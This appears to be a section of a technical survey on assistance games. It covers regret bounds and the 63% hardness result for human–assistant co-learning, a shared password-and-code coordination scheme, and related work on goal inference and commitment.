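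Other attempts change different parts of the game. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) removes the fixed list Θ. In its "open-universe" assistance games, the user's goals can change during the conversation, and a language model keeps proposing and revising hypotheses about them. This partly answers the complaint that a robot can't learn a value its designers left out, though the robot can still consider only the hypotheses the language model proposes. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants by having models interact with each other. The developer sets numerical penalties, such as one for asking a question, and the assistant learns to adjust its behavior to them.

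*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids the inference problem. From existing human-written text, it takes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. The assistant fills in predictable code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. The pretrained Minecraft assistant followed a similar rule, acting only when it could predict what the human would do, and built just 2.3% of the house. Programs probably contain far more predictable stretches than the houses did, so the rule may suit programming but not house-building.

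### When both sides learn

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's policy change too. In their game, a human and an assistant play T short rounds. In each round, the human sees that round's θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. At the start, the assistant doesn't know what her actions mean, and she doesn't know how it will respond.

They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of θs:

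Regret = α·max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

Here r is the reward in one round, πᴴₜ and πᴿₜ are the policies the human and robot use in round t, and α is the fraction of the best total they aim for. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The paper gives learning algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with regret growing roughly as T^(3/4). At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. The computation needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of goals, actions and rounds.

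The number of joint policies is exponential, so the algorithms cannot try them all. Instead, they treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action gets one response from the assistant, and for any θ the human picks the response that suits her best. Adding a response helps less when the menu is already good, because it is more likely to duplicate something she could already get. This property is called *submodularity*, and it allows efficient methods to come within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best menu.

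Ananthakrishnan and colleagues divide the learning unequally. The human runs an algorithm that computes good joint plans from the θs so far and rarely changes the plan, and she plays her half of the current one. The assistant runs a separate general-purpose learner for each of her possible actions and finds out by trial and error which response is rewarded. It needs to know almost nothing about the game, which is convenient for its designer, but no person will run an online optimization algorithm in her head. The theorem shows that two separate learners can reach a good joint plan, but it leaves open whether people ordinarily adapt in a way that is close enough to the algorithm for this to happen.

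### Why 63 percent

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

Suppose a woman may want any of six dishes, and the robot can prepare one of three bases. Base A suits dishes 1 to 4, base B suits 1, 2 and 5, and base C suits 3, 4 and 6. She can signal only by raising a ladle or a bowl, so the robot's policy can use at most two bases. Base A suits the most dishes on its own, but pairing it with either of the others covers only five, while B and C together cover all six. Three bases are few enough to check every pair, but with hundreds of bases and dozens of signals, finding the best set means solving a large coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that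 it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover more than about 63%.

With an assistance learner that did better than 63%, one could answer that question by running the learner on the corresponding game for long enough and checking whether any of its policies earned too much for the second case to be true. Since the learner may use randomness, it follows that no efficient learner can do better than 63% unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and with at least a constant chance of answering yes when it should. Most complexity theorists believe that RP and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

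The result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in less than exponential time would undermine the result only if it ran in polynomial time.

The hardness result is for the worst case and comes from games in which the human has too few signals for all her possible goals. If she can signal every goal separately without losing reward, as in action-separable games, the best plan is easy to compute.

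### A password and a code

The human and the assistant learn faster if they prepare together. In the second algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, they agree beforehand on a code that assigns a sequence of human actions to each assistant policy, and they draw a shared random string of actions to use as a password. Whenever the human's algorithm switches to a new joint plan, she plays the password and then the code for the assistant's new policy. The assistant adopts that policy at once instead of discovering it by trial and error.

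If each player has four actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the password takes 20 rounds and the code takes four. The probability that she ever plays the password by accident is at most one in a million. Regret then grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

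Both guarantees are useful only in the very long run. If the constants omitted from the formulas equal 1 and each player has four actions, the first bound doesn't guarantee the pair any reward until they have played more than 200 billion rounds, and the second until they have played about 80 million. Neither bound alone guarantees anything useful to someone who asks for dinner once a day. However, these are upper bounds on regret, and the researchers think the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster.

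They also fail if the sequence of θs can react to the players. Suppose there are three dishes, the human has two signals, and the pair earns 1 when the robot makes the right dish. The best fixed plan ignores the rarest dish and earns at least two thirds on average. An adversary that picks each dish after studying how both players have behaved so far can hold them to one half, because they can't coordinate their random choices. They therefore lose at least one sixth per round relative to the best fixed plan, however long they play. With five dishes and four signals, the adversary can keep the pair slightly below even 63% of what the best fixed plan earns. A real adversary is unlikely, but a person's preferences may well respond to the assistant.

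Kleine Büning and colleagues study a different kind of repeated play, in which θ stays the same and the robot never sees the reward. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it before she responds. She therefore always knows what the robot will do, so the two don't need a code. Committing first also loses no reward if she responds perfectly, because the two share a reward and the robot's best policy to commit to is its half of the best joint plan.

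When the human responds optimally, the robot can learn to cooperate with an average loss that shrinks to zero, provided that it can identify suboptimal behavior well enough. In experiments with mazes and random decision problems, a robot that chose policies to probe the human's responses estimated the reward much more accurately than ordinary IRL did. If the human is only Boltzmann-rational, the best policy for the robot to commit to may depend on the starting state.
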